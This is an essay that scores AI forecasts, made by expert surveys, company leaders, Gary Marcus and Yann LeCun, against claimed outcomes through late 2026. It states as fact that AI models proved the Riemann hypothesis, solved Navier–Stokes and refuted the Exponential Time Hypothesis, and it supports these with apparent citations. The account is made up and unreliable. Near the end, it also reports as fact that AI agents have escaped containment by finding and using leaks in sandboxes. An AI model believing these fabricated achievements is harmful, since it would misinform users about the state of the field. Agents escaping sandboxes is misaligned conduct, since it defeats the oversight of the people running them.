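| AI Digest's forecasters, early 2025 | $16 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Far too low |
| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Far too slow |
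| LEAP's experts, late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Too slow |
| LEAP's experts, spring 2026 | A time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Almost certainly too slow |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too low |
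| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | $38 billion annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) | Too low |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | "World-class" AI mathematicians within a year | AI settled a problem from 1939 in July 2026 | Roughly right |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Did not happen | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | True of some teams, not of the industry | Too fast |

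The time-horizon forecasts suggest why informed people underestimated the pace of progress. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. If that had doubled every 210 days, the long-run rate as of 2025, it would have reached 3.5 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what the median expert (3.4 hours) and superforecaster (3.5) predicted. At models' faster rate since 2024, a doubling about every 135 days, it would have reached 5.6 hours, close to the six hours Todd predicted.

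He had assumed the slower trend himself a year earlier. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the two. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that has gone from 2% to 4% in a year may reach 8% in the next.

The revenue forecasts were too low for a similar reason. Many of AI Digest's forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold.

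Mathematics surprised almost everybody. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems, in September. The median forecast of ESPAI's respondents was 2054, which still left some chance of a solution by 2026. On the simplest curve with that median, the chance within two years was about 4 or 5%. Todd gave 7% for the period up to December 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the expected date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as late as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.

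### Is Todd's ranking right?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In his view, those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only by a little. He thinks anyone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

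Todd, a proponent, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and a finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress suits that argument. He does publish his own forecasting errors, but they also point towards faster progress, except on revenue, where his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

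His timing favours the conclusion. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. The same applies to any forecast that something will take until 2030. Scoring forecasts before they are due therefore catches those that were too slow but misses some that were too fast.

The misses also share a cause. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro rose, as did the time horizon, because the same models improved faster than before. A forecaster who missed that acceleration would get all three wrong, so counting them as three separate failures exaggerates how bad the forecasters were. The LiveCodeBench Pro result is also shaky because, as a reader commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had each solved one, but they had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2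 solved five, or 33%, which is a smaller advance over the earlier models' combined total than the percentages suggest.

Epoch AI's review of AI Digest's forecasts is a better test of whether forecasters in general underestimated the pace of AI progress, because AI Digest fixed its questions in advance and gave everyone the same deadline. The median forecast was close on a test of machine-learning research (1.1 against an actual 1.13), too low on computer use (60% against 72.6%) and much too low on cybersecurity (62% against 82%). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified and on the share of Americans who would call technology the country's most important problem (2% against about 0.6%). This mixed record came from forecasters who were unusually optimistic about the pace of AI, since half of them expected HLMI by 2030. LEAP's broader panel expected slower progress on the same mathematics benchmark.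 Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most of the panel's, although AI Digest's forecasters had correctly predicted 40% for the end of 2025.

The order of the groups is less certain than the general finding. LEAP's superforecasters expected a slightly longer time horizon than its experts did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that they also expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. On the measure most relevant to automated work, the public, not the superforecasters, expected the slowest progress.

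The rule about company leaders also allows for more error than "a little" suggests. If work forecast to take six months takes 18, it has taken three times as long as forecast. By the same factor, AGI promised in three years could take nine.

### What company leaders promised

Musk's forecasts are the easiest to check because he gives dates. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, objects that Musk has just postponed the date by two years. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars both times and says he got no reply.

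Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. That August he compared talking to GPT-5 to talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject. Within weeks, Fortune (2025) listed disappointment with GPT-5 among the signs of a stock-market bubble. In September 2026 Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought AI was on a short-term path to superintelligence, but that now it might be. His doubt in 2025 is hard to reconcile with his confident statements that year, unless by AGI he meant something much more modest than superintelligence.

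GPT-5 fell short of what Altman had promised, but people who took it as a sign that progress was ending were also wrong. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best model fifteen months later scored 174.

Amodei's forecast about code, made in March 2025, was due by September. In October he said that it had come true for many teams at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but it was plainly not true of software in general. A leader may describe his own laboratory accurately and still be badly wrong about other organisations, which take time to adopt a tool and have older software to maintain.

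That delay also helps explain why the effects on the wider economy remain small. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in output or employment by now, and they were right. Marcus cites new estimates from the San Francisco Federal Reserve that show little improvement in American productivity. This is compatible with the fast growth in AI revenue. A hundred billion dollars a year is a lot for two young companies, but it is only about a third of one per cent of the American economy. Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with early AGI dates predict, but useful only as fast as people with late dates predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports him but that revenue may be a counterexample, since customers were paying far more than either group had predicted.

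Long before there were AI companies, leading researchers made confident forecasts about general intelligence that were wrong by decades. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists dozens of failed or pending forecasts. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. The site also includes a 1970 remark attributed to Marvin Minsky, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, though Minsky said he was misquoted. Because the site leaves out forecasts that came true, it can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts succeed.

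### Gary Marcus

Some of Marcus's forecasts have been right. He correctly doubted Musk's first date for AGI. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. That was true, and it remains true if scaling means only making LLMs bigger, because much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But it was a poor guide to how fast AI would improve. In 2024 he predicted that methods that rely on checkable answers would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, which fits nearly everything that has happened since.

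Marcus's clearest error concerns mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and Schmidt, the former head of Google, had recently predicted that software would become "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called this "pure fantasy" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* They argued that AI had proved only one theorem of middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996, and that tying for 27th place in a school competition would not immediately change that. They also cited the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who doubted that success at the Olympiad would lead directly to research.

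Almost exactly a year later, Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about systems of polynomial equations. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified the result before Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Marcus and Davis had considered results of this kind fantasy, but they arrived very close to Schmidt's schedule, though he may have been a few weeks early. Marcus and Davis were wrong to treat AI's thin record in mathematics as evidence about the next year, because the systems producing that record were changing quickly. Still, "world-class mathematician" is a vague phrase, and a system that settles a famous problem may be unable to choose a worthwhile one.

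When OpenAI released a large batch of results in October 2026, Marcus wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean with no generality at all. He complained that OpenAI had not described its method or said how often the system failed. The complaint is reasonable, because a system that produced 300 solutions in 400 attempts would be far more reliable than one that needed 100,000.

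Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after its release. But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he argued that current AI could not have found it without Alpöge. The proof also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing, and medicine and business have no comparable library. He compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess, a remarkable feat that did not generalise to much else.

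Marcus's strongest point is the one about Lean, which follows from what he predicted in 2024. His point about human guidance applies to this proof but not to Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier, whose core algorithm needed no human guidance. He also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques, but Alpöge described one of its ideas as "new and shocking" in his announcement. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and work as agents. In his post, Marcus mentions his successful prediction about checkable answers but not what he had said about Schmidt.

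Marcus has also committed himself in advance, which few critics do. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, agreed on ten challenges and bet on whether AI would meet at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The challenges range from understanding a new film to writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. In September 2026 Marcus said that AI had met "approximately zero" of them, which now looks too low. One challenge is to learn almost any new video game within hours, and GPT-6 Astra nearly did that with the small games of ARC-AGI-3 the same month. Another is to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and Alpöge and Claude did that with their own argument. Judges could fairly decide that neither feat is broad enough, and AI is still far from meeting eight of the challenges.

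### Yann LeCun

LeCun's claims are harder to score because for many of them he says "never" and gives no date, but one specific claim failed within a year. In a January 2022 interview he said that pushing a table also moves an object on it, and that no system trained only on text would ever learn this, not even a "GPT-5000", because nobody writes it down. By the end of 2022 ChatGPT could answer such questions. His general point, that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world, might still be right even though he chose a bad example. But the example shows how hard it is to judge, without testing, what a system can work out from text.

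In January 2025 he also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs of the current kind, at least as the central component of an AI system. Nearly two years later, the leading agents all have an LLM at the centre, but the five years don't end until the beginning of 2030.

LeCun's position on mathematics has shifted, though he has not drawn much attention to the change. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he told a Seoul audience on 12 October that current AI only reproduces the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception covers both OpenAI's big release six days earlier and the Riemann proof more than a month later. It also weakens his old argument about accumulating error, which implied that LLMs would do worst at long proofs and large programs. He can still hold that the exceptions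 depend on automatic checking, which would bring him close to Marcus's view.

His new position is easier to test. If AI agents made an important discovery in biology or materials science without a proof checker to guide them, he would have to add another exception to it.

### Why the record doesn't settle the date of AGI

If proponents had predicted the past two years better than sceptics, one might expect their AGI dates to be better too. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* applies this reasoning to AI Digest's forecasters, who were about right on benchmarks and whose median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030. It says their record would "naively" put HLMI on track for 2030.

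In the same survey, Epoch AI compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the benchmarks about equally well, and the slight advantage of those with later dates could easily be due to chance. How well someone predicted the benchmarks is therefore almost no help in judging whether to believe their date. For example, if forecasters whose AGI dates are right have a 50% chance of predicting benchmarks well, and those whose dates are wrong have a 45% chance, then learning that a forecaster did well should raise confidence in their date from 50% to about 53%.

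People can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI because they disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Their dates differ largely because Erdil thinks high scores are a weaker sign than Lifland does that a system can do real jobs, so a score they both expected doesn't show which of them is right about AGI.

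Only a tenth of AI Digest's forecasters put HLMI after 2040, so the "late" group consisted mostly of people who expected it in the 2030s. Hardly any of them can have held LeCun's or Marcus's views. People who expected HLMI in 2028 and people who expected it in 2036 forecast benchmarks equally well, but the survey can't show how committed sceptics would have done.

Individual records are even weaker evidence. Three members of the AI Futures Project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the survey, which is impressive, but the published ranks cover only staff who agreed to share them. They did worst on two tests of programming and machine-learning research, where they overestimated AI's performance. Schmidt's success could be luck, since many public figures make bold predictions and people remember the few that come true. He was not campaigning for early AGI either, and in August 2025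 he co-wrote an essay in *The New York Times* urging Silicon Valley to stop obsessing over superhuman AI.

An older tournament supports the same conclusion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and specialists predict events related to existential risk, including progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which favors such programs. Still, a good short-term record may show mainly that someone picked the right trend to extend. Even a forecaster who is right about every benchmark may not know whether the trend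 leads to AGI, because that depends on whether something is missing that the benchmarks don't test.

### Who has changed their mind

Several forecasters moved their dates in November 2026, more because of evidence about AI research than because of mathematics. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for large-scale dangers, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. The article appeared the day before the Riemann announcement, so the proof can't have been the reason. It describes experts responding to signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The same kind of evidence had led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts nine days earlier. If both groups relied on METR's findings at Anthropic, their agreement is much weaker support than two independent revisions would be.

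In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI agents escaping from containment and AI solving major mathematical problems as warning signs. By September he thought that both had appeared. He is scornful of people who say after each advance that nobody had ever doubted it, and then name a new one that would really impress them. Marcus did put such a doubt on record in his remark about Schmidt. Marcus's bet with Brundage also prevents him from shifting his standard in this way, because he can't change the ten challenges now.

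According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blames the escapes on leaks in sandboxes, the restricted environments in which companies run their agents. This doesn't really contradict Aaronson, since an agent still has to find a leak and use it to escape.

Some people may have changed their minds too much. Within days of the Riemann proof, bettors on prediction markets put the chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. P versus NP is the most famous open problem in computer science. Mowshowitz calls the new estimate an overreaction, although he thinks the old one was too low.

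Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for over twenty years, says the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Marcus would accept much of that, because he also thinks the methods work where a computer can check the answer. They draw opposite conclusions because Marcus is thinking of biology, business and robotics, and Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research, where developers can at least test whether a new model scores better than the last.
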